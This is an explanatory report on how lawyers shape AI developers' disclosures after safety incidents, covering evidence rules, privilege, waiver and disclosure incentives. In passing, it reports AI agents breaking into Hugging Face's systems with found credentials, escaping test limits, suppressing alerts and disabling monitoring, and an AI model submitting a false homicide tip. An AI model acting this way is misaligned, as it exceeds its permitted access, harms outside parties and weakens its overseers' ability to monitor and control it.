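# How legal counsel shapes what AI developers disclose after safety incidents

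## What counts as a disclosure, and where do lawyers come in?

A safety incident is an event in which an AI system harms someone, escapes the limits its developer set for it, or comes close to doing either. An incident disclosure is any account of that event that the developer gives to someone outside the company, such as a blog post, a phone call to the firm whose server an AI agent entered, an answer to a subpoena, or a paragraph in a share prospectus. The developer's lawyers (its counsel, whether on staff or at an outside firm) help shape many of these accounts because anything the company tells outsiders can be used as evidence in a lawsuit.

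Suppose an engineer at an AI company reads the logs on a Sunday and finds that a test agent logged in to another company's server on Friday night. Nobody knows yet whether the agent copied anything. A reporter has heard a rumour and plans to publish on Tuesday. Before then, the developer could announce that it is investigating, tell only the other company, describe everything in the logs and risk getting some of it wrong, or say nothing. What it discloses will depend largely on whom it is telling.

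### Five audiences

Victims need the facts most urgently because they have to change passwords and check their systems. They are also likely plaintiffs, and they sometimes know more than the developer does. KQED reported that in July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that Hugging Face shut down the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the incident to its own testing.

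When a victim gets a private notice, the public usually learns of the incident later. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved Philadelphia homicide while working on an assignment to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic told the police department on 7 October and planned to publish a report afterwards, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). The notice came 81 days after the tip, though the dates alone do not show how long Anthropic had known about it.

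Regulators differ from both because they can compel answers. The Alabama Attorney General's Office announced in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) that the attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. A regulator may therefore get facts that no blog post contains and later publish them. The California Attorney General's Office alleges in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI admitted to the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

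The schedule of a share offering largely determines when investors receive disclosures, and the wording tends to be general. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) counts 93 pages of risk factors in the 335-page prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026. *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (ABC News, 2026) quotes the prospectus's admission that the company's safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". Investors learn from this that failures have happened, but not when, how often or to whom.

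Outside investigators can see far more than any of these, on terms they agree with the company. OpenAI asked METR, a research firm that evaluates AI systems, to audit the Hugging Face incident, and gave it a technical contact on OpenAI's safety team. The investigator and the company then negotiate separately over what the investigator may publish.

Developers disclose the same facts at different times, partly because the duties differ and partly because each audience can do different things with the facts. Information given to one audience can also reach another. A police department that gets a private notice can call a press conference, and a plaintiff's lawyer can read a prospectus.

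### The claims a developer faces

In a negligence claim, the claimant argues that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that the failure caused harm. Incident reports often describe what the company knew beforehand, which matters a great deal in these claims. A product liability claim requires a defect in the product, such as an unsafe design or a missing warning, but in many cases the claimant need not prove carelessness. A deceptive-practices claim is about what the company told its customers or the public. A public nuisance claim is about conduct that endangers or interferes with the community at large, and the usual remedy is a court order to stop it.

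Plaintiffs combine these freely. According to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*, Florida's June 2026 suit over ChatGPT has ten counts: four of deceptive and unfair practices, two of negligence, two of product liability, one of fraudulent misrepresentation and one of public nuisance. California's suit of 16 November, over Hugging Face and other incidents, alleges unfair competition and public nuisance. The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant found responsible, as Smalley (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*. Part of its case is that OpenAI's assurances about safety were deceptive. OpenAI replied that its response had been extensive and transparent, according to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*,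 which reported both positions.

Computer misuse means getting into someone's system without permission, or causing another to do so. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a public interest law group, sued OpenAI for computer misuse and unfair competition in September 2026. In *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, Lotz (2026) reports that the group alleges the agents "knowingly" entered Hugging Face's systems and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused this with actual knowledge or in wilful blindness. Lotz also cites a California law under which a defendant cannot escape liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own. A press statement that emphasises the agent's autonomy may therefore improve public opinion of the developer but do very little for its defence in a California court.

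Securities fraud is knowingly or recklessly misleading investors about something that would matter to their decision. None of the three suits above includes a securities fraud claim, but such claims become a much larger worry once a company sells shares on a public exchange.

### Five rules of evidence

Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand relevant testimony and documents from the other, including e-mails, chat messages, logs and discarded drafts. It comes after the complaint is filed, so a plaintiff usually has to base the complaint on what is already public. In its complaint, the Florida Attorney General's Office claimed personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements, and pleaded everything else "upon information and belief".

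Attorney-client privilege lets a company withhold confidential communications with its lawyers made to get or give legal advice. It protects the communications but not the underlying facts. For example, an engineer does not have to hand over a memo she wrote for counsel about what an AI agent did, but the other side can still ask her under oath what the agent did.

Work-product protection shields material that a company or its lawyers prepare because they expect a lawsuit. It is strong for the lawyers' opinions and weaker for facts, which an opponent can sometimes obtain by showing a real need.

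Waiver is the loss of either protection, usually because the company shared the material or relied on it. A developer that sends its investigator's report to a regulator, or quotes from it to defend itself in the press, may no longer be able to keep the report from plaintiffs.

An admission is a party's own statement, which its opponent may use against it in court. It can be an ordinary descriptive sentence rather than a confession. In August 2026, fifteen state attorneys general, writing through the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), asked OpenAI to stop all evaluations that prompt its models "to pursue advanced exploitation using complex attack paths", a phrase they took from OpenAI's post about the incident.

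### From the first alert to the correction

On Sunday, the engineers handle detection. They interpret the logs and decide whether to shut the agent down. Counsel is normally not involved yet.

After a suspected cyberattack, companies increasingly call a lawyer before anyone else, according to *Do the Legal Rules Governing the Confidentiality of Cyber Incident Response* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2022), and attorneys directed half of the investigations that the security firm CrowdStrike carried out in 2020. An executive or the head of security usually makes the call. Counsel works out which legal deadlines may have started and advises on who should write about the event, and to whom. AI developers might not call a lawyer first in every case. Companies hit by other kinds of incident typically hire lawyers only for a specific legal question or when they expect a lawsuit, according to *How Privilege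 Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023). Woods told The Stack that the lawyer-led approach is much less common in the UK, where litigation over breaches matters less. A developer would probably call lawyers at once if its agent entered a stranger's server, because that looks like a cyberattack, but counsel may first hear about a chatbot's dangerous advice from the user's lawyer.

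The next step is a litigation hold, an instruction to preserve records because the company expects a lawsuit or an investigation. Counsel decides when to issue it and what it covers. Engineers have to find the records and switch off automatic deletion, which is a lot of work when thousands of agent runs each leave logs. Sometimes an outsider demands that a company preserve records. The fifteen attorneys general listed eleven categories of material for OpenAI to keep and warned of spoliation sanctions, the penalties a court can impose for destroying evidence. One category covered internal reviews and public statements about the intrusion, which is broad enough to include drafts of a press release. Even if OpenAI keeps those drafts, it could still claim privilege to avoid handing some of them over.

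The company then hires experts for two kinds of work, which The Circuit Rider, a lawyers' journal, distinguishes in the case of data breaches. Finding the cause, measuring the damage and repairing the system are business tasks, while giving legally sufficient notice and preparing for litigation are legal ones. Engineers know best which experts could do the business tasks, but counsel often wants to hire them anyway, because a consultant's work is more likely to be protected from discovery if the consultant works for the lawyers. Morrison Foerster's *Six Considerations to Preserve Privilege* urges clients to make these protections a priority from the outset, and Shumaker's *Preserving Privilege in Cyber Incident Response* adds that the aim is candid legal analysis rather than hiding bad facts. Both firms have an interest in giving this advice, but it may still be right.

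Suppose a developer's press staff draft a statement based on what the engineers told them. It says that a flaw in the test environment let an agent into another company's server, and that the agent took no data. Counsel checks whether anyone has established that a flaw was the cause, and whether "took no data" rests on a complete log or only on not having found anything so far. Counsel also asks whether the developer has told the other company and, if so, whether the draft matches what it said. Counsel can recommend cuts and can advise that a legal duty requires a sentence to stay in. The executives decide whether to accept the advice, and a chief executive who wants to say more may do so over counsel's objection.

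On Tuesday the company publishes a statement saying that it has found unauthorised activity in a test and is investigating. Executives choose the time, press staff choose the channel, and counsel advises on the order in which to notify people, so that the victim and any regulator entitled to early notice do not learn about it from the news.

The last step is correction, which may never happen. A week later, the engineers find that the agent did copy a file. Counsel has to judge whether the earlier statements, public or private, now mislead anyone the company owes an accurate account. Executives decide whether to amend the post quietly, publish a new one or wait for the full report. The original and corrected versions both survive, so a plaintiff can compare them.

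### Telling legal caution from everything else

Readers can't tell from Tuesday's thin statement who kept the details out. Counsel may have cut a sentence about the flaw because it looked like an admission, or an engineer may have cut it because nobody had confirmed it. The security team may have objected because describing a vulnerability before it is fixed helps the next attacker. Boone reports that OpenAI's agent exploited a previously unknown vulnerability in the Hugging Face attack. The press staff may also have thought the sentence sounded bad. A late disclosure can have the same causes. For example, OpenAI could not have announced its part in the attack before it knew that the agents were its own.

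Even the people involved disagree about motive. OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff around the start of October 2026, including Tomek Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact. Korbak says OpenAI cited his communication with METR as the reason, but only orally. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI said it had found a pattern of violations of its rules on handling information, but it did not link the firings to METR or give specifics. A lawyer worried about an employment suit might well advise withholding the specifics, but a manager might also do so without consulting a lawyer.

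Claims about counsel's influence need to be graded by the strength of their evidence. Counsel's role is documented when a court record, a filing, a company statement or a participant's account establishes it. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* names Wilson Sonsini as the law firm working on Anthropic's share listing, and Cooley and Wachtell as the firms working on OpenAI's. This documents that lawyers worked on the offerings, but not which sentences they changed.

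Readers can reasonably infer that lawyers played a role when the task is one they ordinarily perform and the result is consistent with their involvement. California alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen outside communications. Companies seldom answer a subpoena without lawyers, so if the state describes the redactions fairly, counsel very probably had a say in them. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office.

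Counsel's role is unknown when other explanations fit about as well. One example is the 81 days before the Philadelphia police heard from Anthropic. Legal review could account for some of that time, and so could the time it took to notice one false web form among many automated tasks.

The known cases are a skewed sample. Court filings, subpoenas and leaked letters exist mostly because something went wrong badly enough for someone to investigate. Lotz mentions reports of tens of thousands of other possible cases of problematic behaviour by AI agents, and very few incidents have led to a lawsuit. A developer that told the victim within a day, fixed the flaw and was never sued leaves little to study, even if its lawyers urged this. A developer that successfully hid an incident leaves even less. The known cases could therefore make counsel look more or less obstructive than they usually are,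 and nobody outside the companies can yet say which.

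## Why can a truthful statement create liability, and how does that change its wording?

Suppose the developer whose test agent logged in to another company's server publishes a completely truthful statement about the incident. A plaintiff can still read it to a jury. American courts generally exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside the courtroom and offered to prove what it asserts, because the opposing side can't cross-examine the speaker about it when it is made. But Rule 801(d)(2) of the Federal Rules of Evidence exempts a party's own statements when its opponent offers them.

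### How a statement becomes evidence

The rule covers more than confessions. According to the committee notes in the U.S. Code's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2013), the speaker needs no first-hand knowledge, and the statement need not have been against the company's interest. The rulemakers removed the word "admissions" from the heading in 2011 because a statement can qualify without admitting anything. An engineer's chat message about her own work counts as much as a press release, and so do internal records not meant for publication. A company can also adopt someone else's account, such as by endorsing the victim's timeline. In a civil case, even silence can count as agreement if the company would naturally have protested against a false accusation.

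This works in one direction only. The developer cannot normally offer its own reassuring post as proof that the reassurance was true, so at trial a public statement mostly helps the other side. (A U.S. Supreme Court order amended Rule 801 from 1 December 2026, but the proposal listed in Aspen Publishing's *Federal Rules of Evidence with Advisory Committee Notes and Legislative History* (2026) concerned witnesses' earlier statements, which fall under a different part of the rule.)

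A company's statements also show what it knew and when. To prove negligence, a plaintiff usually has to show that a reasonable developer would have foreseen the danger, and a warning the developer published years earlier is good evidence of that. The California Attorney General's complaint points out that OpenAI has warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and it calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable". Boone reports that the state also relies on OpenAI's disclosures in the autumn that agents deployed inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. A plaintiff can also use an outsider's warning, and the hearsay ban does not apply if the only purpose is to show that the company received it.

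Plaintiffs and regulators also use public statements to decide which documents to demand. The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) defines the incident as everything described in OpenAI's blog post or Hugging Face's technical report, and specifies the date of each version. Three of its sixteen requests cite the post. One of them quotes the post's phrase about models that "identified and used publicly exposed credentials" on other services and asks for all materials on such cases. The subpoena also demands drafts and treats each differing version as a separate document. A vaguer post would not have prevented all of these requests, because another one quotes a Reuters report about notes that an agent had left for future versions of itself.

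### Fixes, investigations and offers to settle

If a developer cuts its test machines off from the internet after an incident, Rule 407 prevents a plaintiff from using that change to argue that the developer was at fault. Evidence of a later measure that would have made the harm less likely is not admissible to prove negligence, culpable conduct, a product defect or the need for a warning.

The committee notes in the U.S. Code's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2023) give two reasons for Rule 407, which bars using a later fix to prove fault. The first is that a fix is weak evidence of fault. Baron Bramwell, an English judge, mocked the inference in 1869 on the ground that people who learn from experience were not necessarily fools beforehand. The second, which the notes give more weight, is that companies should not be afraid to make things safer. An undated teaching note, *The Exploding Pinto*,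 objects that no data test whether they would be afraid without the rule. A treatise chapter, *§ 13.02 Rationale*, suggests that a lawyer would advise the repair even without the rule, because the next victim could use the first accident to show that the owner knew of the danger.

The protection also has gaps. A developer that argues no safeguard could have stopped the agent puts feasibility in dispute, and the plaintiff may then show the jury the safeguard the developer installed a week after the incident. The rule also covers only measures taken after the injury, so a developer that tightened its controls after a harmless first escape cannot use the rule to exclude evidence of that change if a second escape does damage.

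Courts disagree about how closely the fix must relate to the injury. *Limiting Limited Liability* (McQuillan, 2023) contrasts two rulings on this question. A federal court in Ohio required a causal connection between the fix and the injury, while the Seventh Circuit excluded evidence of a changed warning label and held the manufacturer's motive irrelevant. This difference could matter a lot for AI developers, who constantly change their models and safeguards for many reasons.

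State evidence rules also differ, and California and Florida have both sued OpenAI in their own courts. At least 42 states have modelled their evidence codes on the federal one, with variations. *Rule 407 Subsequent remedial measures* of the Hawaii Revised Statutes lets a plaintiff in a product liability case use a later fix to prove a dangerous defect. *Rule 407. Subsequent Remedial Measures; Notification of Defect* of the Texas Rules of Evidence lets a manufacturer's written notice of a defect to a purchaser be used to prove the defect. If a Texas court treated an AI model as a product, an honest letter telling customers about a flaw could be used as evidence of that flaw.

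The analysis behind a fix gets much less legal protection than the fix. In 1974 a Pan Am airliner flew into a mountainside in Bali. The airline had just finished an internal report on its own safety problems, and seven of the report's eight authors were experienced Pan Am crew members. The Ninth Circuit approved the report's use at trial in *In re Aircrash in Bali, Indonesia* (1989), treating it as a statement by employees about their work. The report did not count as a remedial measure taken after the crash, because it was dated one day later and had taken months to write. The court also approved the use of a later report by the aviation regulator, because Pan Am had been legally obliged to cooperate with it. The jury found wilful misconduct by Pan Am's management, which removed a treaty limit on damages of $75,000 per passenger.

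The judges did not decide whether a company's own study after an accident counts as a remedial measure. They noted that two courts had protected only the measures themselves and that a third had protected a post-event report. In *Rigsbee v. City and County of Honolulu* (2019), the court refused to exclude or limit a fire department's investigation report on a line-of-duty death, although the city argued that the report contained evidence of remedial measures. A developer's post-incident analysis is therefore at real risk of reaching the jury unless privilege covers it.

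A plaintiff can use a company's own statement about the cause of an incident to prove fault, such as "Our monitoring missed the escape for two days," but usually can't use a description of a fix, such as "We have cut our test machines off from the internet." A cautious lawyer would question the first sentence and keep the second. When a developer publishes a list of improvements with no diagnosis, the omission may reflect legal advice, or the engineers may not have finished their diagnosis.

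Rule 408 protects offers to settle a disputed claim and what the parties say while negotiating. But the developer's first call to the company its agent hacked usually comes before anyone has made a claim, and a House committee quoted in the rule's notes observed that it is hard to tell when informal dealings end and negotiations begin. A plaintiff can still use settlement evidence for other purposes, such as proving that the company knew of a problem. Statements made to a regulator in civil settlement talks may also be admitted in a later criminal case. Rule 409 is narrower. If a developer tells an injured user "we will pay your hospital bill, because our filter failed", the jury cannot hear the offer as proof of liability, but it may hear the statement that the filter failed. Counsel therefore have a reason to keep the first call short and save candour for formal negotiations, which leaves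 the victim without the facts for weeks.

### The cost of saying too little

If these were the only rules, counsel could simply advise silence. Other claims punish companies for what they leave out.

A claim for failure to warn does not require a public statement. The Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance* describes a plaintiff who claims that OpenAI did not warn customers that ChatGPT's advice was unreliable, and that it misrepresented what the model could do.

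Deception claims often concern statements made before the incident. California alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. In its defence, OpenAI says that since the attack it has published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the affected organisations, according to Smalley. But even a perfect account in July could not have changed what the company had promised in earlier years. Florida alleges that the company "actively downplayed" ChatGPT's dangerous errors, according to the state Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier files first nation state led lawsuit against OpenAI*. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state wants civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation.

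A half-truth is a literally true statement that misleads because of what it omits. If a developer writes that its agent "did not access payment data" but leaves out that the agent copied every user's password, the sentence is accurate, but most readers will draw a false conclusion. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that pure silence does not violate the main securities fraud rule on misleading statements, but that half-truths do. The Court compared a child who doesn't tell his parents he ate a whole cake with one who tells them he had dessert. Share offerings have stricter rules, which require a company to include certain facts even if it has not raised the subject.

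The same reasoning applies to risk warnings. If a company's agents have already escaped, a prospectus warning that they "may" escape presents a past event as only a possibility. Anthropic's prospectus avoids this by disclosing past failures alongside possible future ones. A securities lawyer would want that wording, whether or not one drafted it.

Counsel has to manage both risks in the same few sentences, because each fact about the cause can help prove negligence, and each omission from a subject the company has raised can help prove deception. One common solution is to raise very few subjects. A company that writes "We are investigating unauthorised activity in a test" discloses little about the cause and promises little. Adding "customers' data is safe" makes the statement friendlier but legally riskier, because the company then has to be right about the data and mention any important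 exception. A good lawyer should often resist that reassurance more than any other sentence, even though it's the one press staff most want.

### What the stock phrases assert

Suppose the developer settles on this (invented) text: "In an unprecedented incident, a limited number of files were accessed. To date, we have no evidence that customer data was misused."

The phrase "no evidence that data was misused" describes the result of a search, which doesn't directly establish what happened. It could mean that engineers read complete logs and found nothing, or that there were no logs to read. A company can have an innocent reason for using the phrase, because a negative can be impossible to prove and "no data was misused" would then claim more than anyone knows. Either wording could still be true if an agent had copied data that nobody has yet misused.

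"Limited" is true of any number of files short of all of them, whether forty or four million. But early counts are often wrong, and a company that publishes three different totals in a week will look incompetent or dishonest.

"To date" limits the sentence to what the company had found by the day it posted. If the engineers find misuse on Thursday, the Tuesday post is still accurate, and the company can call its next post an update. Honest investigators need some phrase like this. But it does not protect a company that leaves out signs of misuse it already has, and readers cannot tell from it whether anyone is still looking.

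"Files were accessed" leaves out who accessed them. The subject could be the agent, the engineer who ran the test without safeguards, or the company, and each suggests a different defendant or degree of fault. But the writer may not know yet who accessed the files, as OpenAI at first did not in July.

Calling an incident "unprecedented" helps a defendant argue that nobody could have foreseen it. OpenAI used the word in July, and California's "entirely foreseeable" is close to a direct reply. A developer may use the word sincerely, and it can usefully alert other developers to a new kind of danger. But it also gives opponents a reason to look for precedents. In their August letter to OpenAI, the fifteen attorneys general led by the Iowa Attorney General's Office cited press reports of earlier tests in which monitoring systems had been disconnected. They also used the word against OpenAI, describing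 its "unprecedented and alarming misconduct".

A more informative version of the invented statement might read: "Our agent had access for 52 hours. We have logs for 40 of them, and they show that it opened 312 files and copied none. We have no logs for the other 12 hours." This is much harder to attack as a half-truth. But it also reveals that logs are missing, which a negligence lawyer could use, so counsel could reasonably worry about it even though victims need this version.

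### When is silence cheaper?

A simple model shows how reducing one of the two risks can increase the other. The figures are invented, and no public evidence shows that lawyers at any AI developer calculate this way.

Let L be the developer's expected liability once the facts are known, C the added cost of having concealed them, and p the chance that they emerge anyway. If the developer discloses, it pays L. If it stays silent, it pays L + C only if the facts emerge, which averages p(L + C). Disclosure is therefore cheaper when p is greater than L/(L + C).

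If L = $40 million and C = $60 million, the threshold is 40/(40 + 60), or 0.4, so a developer that thinks its secret has a 50% chance of getting out should disclose. If C is only $10 million, the threshold rises to 40/(40 + 10), or 0.8, and the same developer can expect to save money by keeping quiet.

A reporting duty with penalties raises C. If it adds $20 million to the lower figure, the threshold drops from 0.8 to about 0.57. A duty can also raise p if the regulator can inspect records, and whistleblowers raise p too. The fifteen attorneys general demanded that OpenAI take no action against staff for protected whistleblowing. The Alabama Attorney General also asked OpenAI to identify everyone who had raised a concern about the safety of model testing, which would give the state a list of people to interview. Privilege can lower p by making a plaintiff less likely to find the document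 that explains the facts, and it may lower C by hiding who in the company knew what.

The model leaves out a good deal:

- L is not really the same in both cases. Early disclosure lets victims change their passwords, which reduces the harm, but it may also prompt lawsuits that nobody would otherwise have brought. How often it does is an empirical question.
- The developer can disclose part of the facts, and most do.
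- The victim may already know. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to the FBI by the time OpenAI traced it, so OpenAI could never have kept the attack itself secret.
- One disclosure can expose other incidents. Alabama asked for documents on every other unauthorised intrusion by an OpenAI model.
- Executives may discount a cost that arrives in five years, when someone else will be running the company.
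- Where the law requires a report, staying silent is illegal, and counsel can't properly treat the penalty as a price.

I think the third point matters most in practice, because the developer often can't control whether outsiders learn of the event and can control only when they learn its cause.

### How outsiders read silence

The threshold model assumes that silence has no downside as long as the facts stay hidden. In 1981, Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* challenged that assumption by showing that sceptical readers can treat silence itself as bad news.

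Suppose incidents range evenly in severity from 0 to 100, every company knows its own score, and companies can stay silent but cannot lie. If all of them stay silent, readers assume the average, 50, so every company with a score below 50 gains by publishing. Readers then assume the silent companies average 75, so those between 50 and 75 publish too. This continues until all but the worst company have published. On this argument, a developer gains little by withholding details, because readers will assume the worst.

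The argument fails if publishing leads to expensive lawsuits. Suppose the lawsuits harm a company as much as 20 extra points of severity would. Companies with severity scores above 60 then stay silent. Readers assume that silent companies average 80, and a company at 60 does no better by publishing, because the lawsuits bring its effective score to 80 as well.

It also fails if readers can't tell whether the company knows anything, as Ronald Dye showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). If there is a one in four chance that a company does not know its own score, the process stops at about 67. Companies with the worst third of incidents stay silent, and readers cannot distinguish them from companies that are still investigating. This fits AI incidents well, because developers sometimes don't know what their agents have done. Routine legal caution has a similar effect. If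 every company's lawyers advise it to say little, readers can infer little from a thin statement about how bad the incident was. Readers also have to know that an incident happened before they can be sceptical about it.

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012), by Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, models a firm that chooses how much to learn about the dangers of its product. The firm investigates less if it must publish whatever it finds than if it may keep bad results to itself, so mandatory disclosure can leave consumers worse off. This result holds when firms are liable only for negligence or not at all. It does not hold under strict liability, where a firm pays for the harm regardless of fault, because the firm gains nothing by hiding the risk.

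An AI developer that had to report every escape it detected might keep fewer logs or search them less often to avoid having to report. That would be risky. California faults OpenAI for having "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had left the test environment, so a developer that stops looking may avoid a duty to report but still face a negligence claim for not having looked.

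## What does privilege protect in an incident investigation, and what does protecting it cost?

A developer that does look for the cause of an incident creates a record of what it finds. Suppose the company whose test agent logged in to a stranger's server asks a security firm to work out how the agent got there. A useful report would name the flaw, show who knew about it and recommend changes. Engineers need the report to prevent another escape, and a plaintiff would want to use it as evidence in court. Whether the plaintiff can get it depends on who ordered it, why, and who else has read it. Lawyers therefore want to settle these points early, often before anyone knows what happened.

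### What employees and experts tell counsel

A company can talk to its lawyers only through people, which makes it hard to decide whose conversations attorney-client privilege covers. A lower court had limited the privilege to officers with a "substantial role" in directing the company's legal response. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected that limit because lower-level employees can get a company into serious legal trouble and naturally have the facts its lawyers need. So if counsel, in order to advise the company, asks a junior engineer what she saw in an AI agent's logs, her confidential answer is privileged even though she has no say in legal strategy.

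What a witness saw is not privileged. Witnesses' names, photographs and raw test data may also be open to discovery, according to *Privilege and the post-incident investigation*, 2026 guidance from the law firm Reed Smith. But this rule does not make the lawyer's own file discoverable. In a 2025 Colorado case, a former deputy sheriff sought the notes of a lawyer who had investigated her claim, citing the Supreme Court's statement in *Upjohn* that privilege does not protect underlying facts. McGuireWoods' *Upjohn's Potentially Ambiguous Statement Leads Another Litigant Astray* (2025) treats her reading of that statement as a recurring mistake.

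Experts are a harder case because they are neither the client nor the lawyer. A judge sentenced Louis Kovel, a former tax agent working for a tax law firm, to a year in prison for contempt because he refused to tell a grand jury what one of the firm's clients had told him. In *United States v. Kovel* (1961), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit vacated the sentence and sent the case back for more facts. It reasoned that a lawyer who doesn't speak the client's language can use an interpreter without losing the privilege, and that other specialists can play a similar part. But the court added that a law firm cannot bring scientists or investigators under the privilege just by hiring them when they are "operating under their own steam".

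A security specialist who explains to counsel what an agent's log entries mean is fairly close to an interpreter. If the same specialist looks for the flaw so that engineers can fix it, that is ordinary technical work, even if a lawyer signed the specialist's contract.

### Documents with two purposes

Most investigations after an accident serve both legal and non-legal purposes, and federal courts disagree about when privilege covers them. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. applies attorney-client privilege if obtaining legal advice was "one of the significant purposes" of an internal investigation, even if a regulation required the company to investigate. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, requires legal advice to be the primary purpose, which is usually harder to show. The Supreme Court agreed to hear a case on this question but dismissed it in 2023 without deciding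 the question. State privilege law governs claims under state law, so neither test necessarily applies to the suits that California and Florida have brought against OpenAI.

Work-product protection has its own test. According to Reed Smith, a document qualifies if the company made it because it expected a lawsuit and would not otherwise have made it in substantially similar form. It isn't enough that a lawsuit was foreseeable or was later filed.

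Suppose the developer writes a review after every serious test failure, including the server break-in, and counsel reads the break-in review. The company would have written that review without any lawsuit, so it fails the legal test. In a 1991 case over an arson claim, an insurer argued that its specialised investigations were out of the ordinary because company policy required one for every arson loss. The court concluded that the policy made them routine. By this logic, an AI developer that publicly promises to investigate every serious incident makes the results easier for plaintiffs to obtain. A cautious lawyer could object to a good safety commitment for that reason, though no public evidence shows that one has.

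A document can meet the test for privilege but fail the test for work product. In a discrimination case against George Washington University, an investigator's interview notes were privileged because the university wanted legal advice, but they were not work product because she took similar notes in every investigation.

A plaintiff can sometimes obtain part of a protected report too. After two workers died at a logistics facility, a New York federal court accepted that DuPont's report on the cause was work product. But because the only direct witnesses were dead and other people's memories had faded, the court ordered the company to hand over the factual parts. It let DuPont black out the analysis, the recommendations and the lawyers' opinions. A plaintiff suing an AI developer might make a similar argument about a model version the developer has deleted, because nobody outside the company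 could run it.

### How sharing findings can waive protection

Police, regulators, insurers and business partners want to read the investigation report, and giving any of them even part of it may waive privilege over the rest. Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke, in *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*, list what a court would consider: whether the company disclosed the material for a tactical advantage, whether it released only the favourable part, and how much of the underlying analysis it revealed. They conclude that it is safest to give regulators and the public nothing based on privileged testing, or as little as possible.

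That advice is easy to over-apply. Publishing a fact such as "The agent used a stolen password" reveals no legal advice, even if the company's lawyers also know it. Saying "Our lawyers' experts reviewed the system and found it sound" is much riskier, because it uses the conclusion of a confidential analysis while withholding the analysis itself.

A company can also waive privilege by what it argues in court. If a developer defends itself by testifying that it believed its tests were lawful, it has put its state of mind "at issue," as courts say, and its opponents may ask what its lawyers had told it.

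### Breach reports in court

The closest precedents for AI incidents are rulings on data breach reports. Debevoise's *Protecting Privilege in Cyber Incident Response* (2026) compares the main ones. Mandiant and Verizon were the security investigators in the cases discussed below.

| Case | Who did the work | What weighed with the court | Protected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target, 2015 | Two Verizon teams, one of them working for counsel | Counsel's team informed the lawyers while the other ran a separate inquiry | Mostly |
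| Experian, 2017 | An outside firm that first delivered its report to outside counsel | The report would have been different without the expected lawsuits | Yes |
| Premera, 2017 | Mandiant, both before and after outside counsel arrived | Its task stayed the same, and only its reporting line and labels changed | No |
| Capital One, 2020 | Mandiant, which the bank had engaged before the breach | The bank would have needed similar work anyway, and paid from a "business critical" fund | No |
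| Clark Hill, 2021 | Two firms, on paper | Counsel's firm did most of the work, and nothing showed that the other did any | No |

Target ran a dual-track investigation of its data breach, with one inquiry for its lawyers and a parallel one for ordinary business purposes. The banks suing Target challenged 370 entries on its list of withheld documents, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *In re Target Corporation Customer Data Security Breach Litigation*. They argued that Target would have had to investigate the breach even if no one had sued, to reassure customers and fix its systems, as Hunton's *Federal Court Attorney-Client Privilege and Work Product Doctrine Upheld* recounts. Target replied that its second investigation served that purpose. Law firms' summaries agree that a second Verizon team carried out this investigation but differ on whom the team worked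 for. Hogan Lovells' *Target Court Upholds Attorney-Client Privilege in Cyber Investigations* names several credit card brands, while a summary on JD Supra says Target hired the team itself.

Clark Hill, itself a law firm, could not show that. The judge suspected the firm had set up two tracks mainly to "help shield material from disclosure". The important difference from Target was probably whether each company could have learned what happened from its business track alone.

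The number of people who read an investigator's analysis can also affect whether it is privileged. In a 2024 ruling over a breach at Samsung, the court found that the company's wide circulation of its investigator's analysis undermined the claim that the investigator was only helping the lawyers.

Among these factors, a security firm's task is much better evidence of why the company hired it than the account that paid the bill. A company that has read the Capital One ruling can send the next invoice to its legal department, and the more companies do this, the less a court can learn from who paid. The Premera judge had already noticed the same problem with labels.

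### The advice lawyers now give

The 2026 guidance draws closely on these cases. Debevoise advises that outside counsel should hire the investigators under a contract that covers what counsel needs to assess legal duties and respond to litigation. It also advises that the legal department should pay, few people should receive the report, and repairs should be out of scope. Reed Smith adds that counsel should first write a memo naming the likely claimants and explaining how the legal investigation will differ from any review the business would do anyway.

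If the developer did this after the server break-in, its own engineers would trace the agent's path, close the flaw and write up their work assuming that a plaintiff will read it. Counsel would hire a separate firm to establish whether the developer broke a computer misuse law, whom it has to notify and what it might owe. Both teams would want the same logs and probably the same engineers' time.

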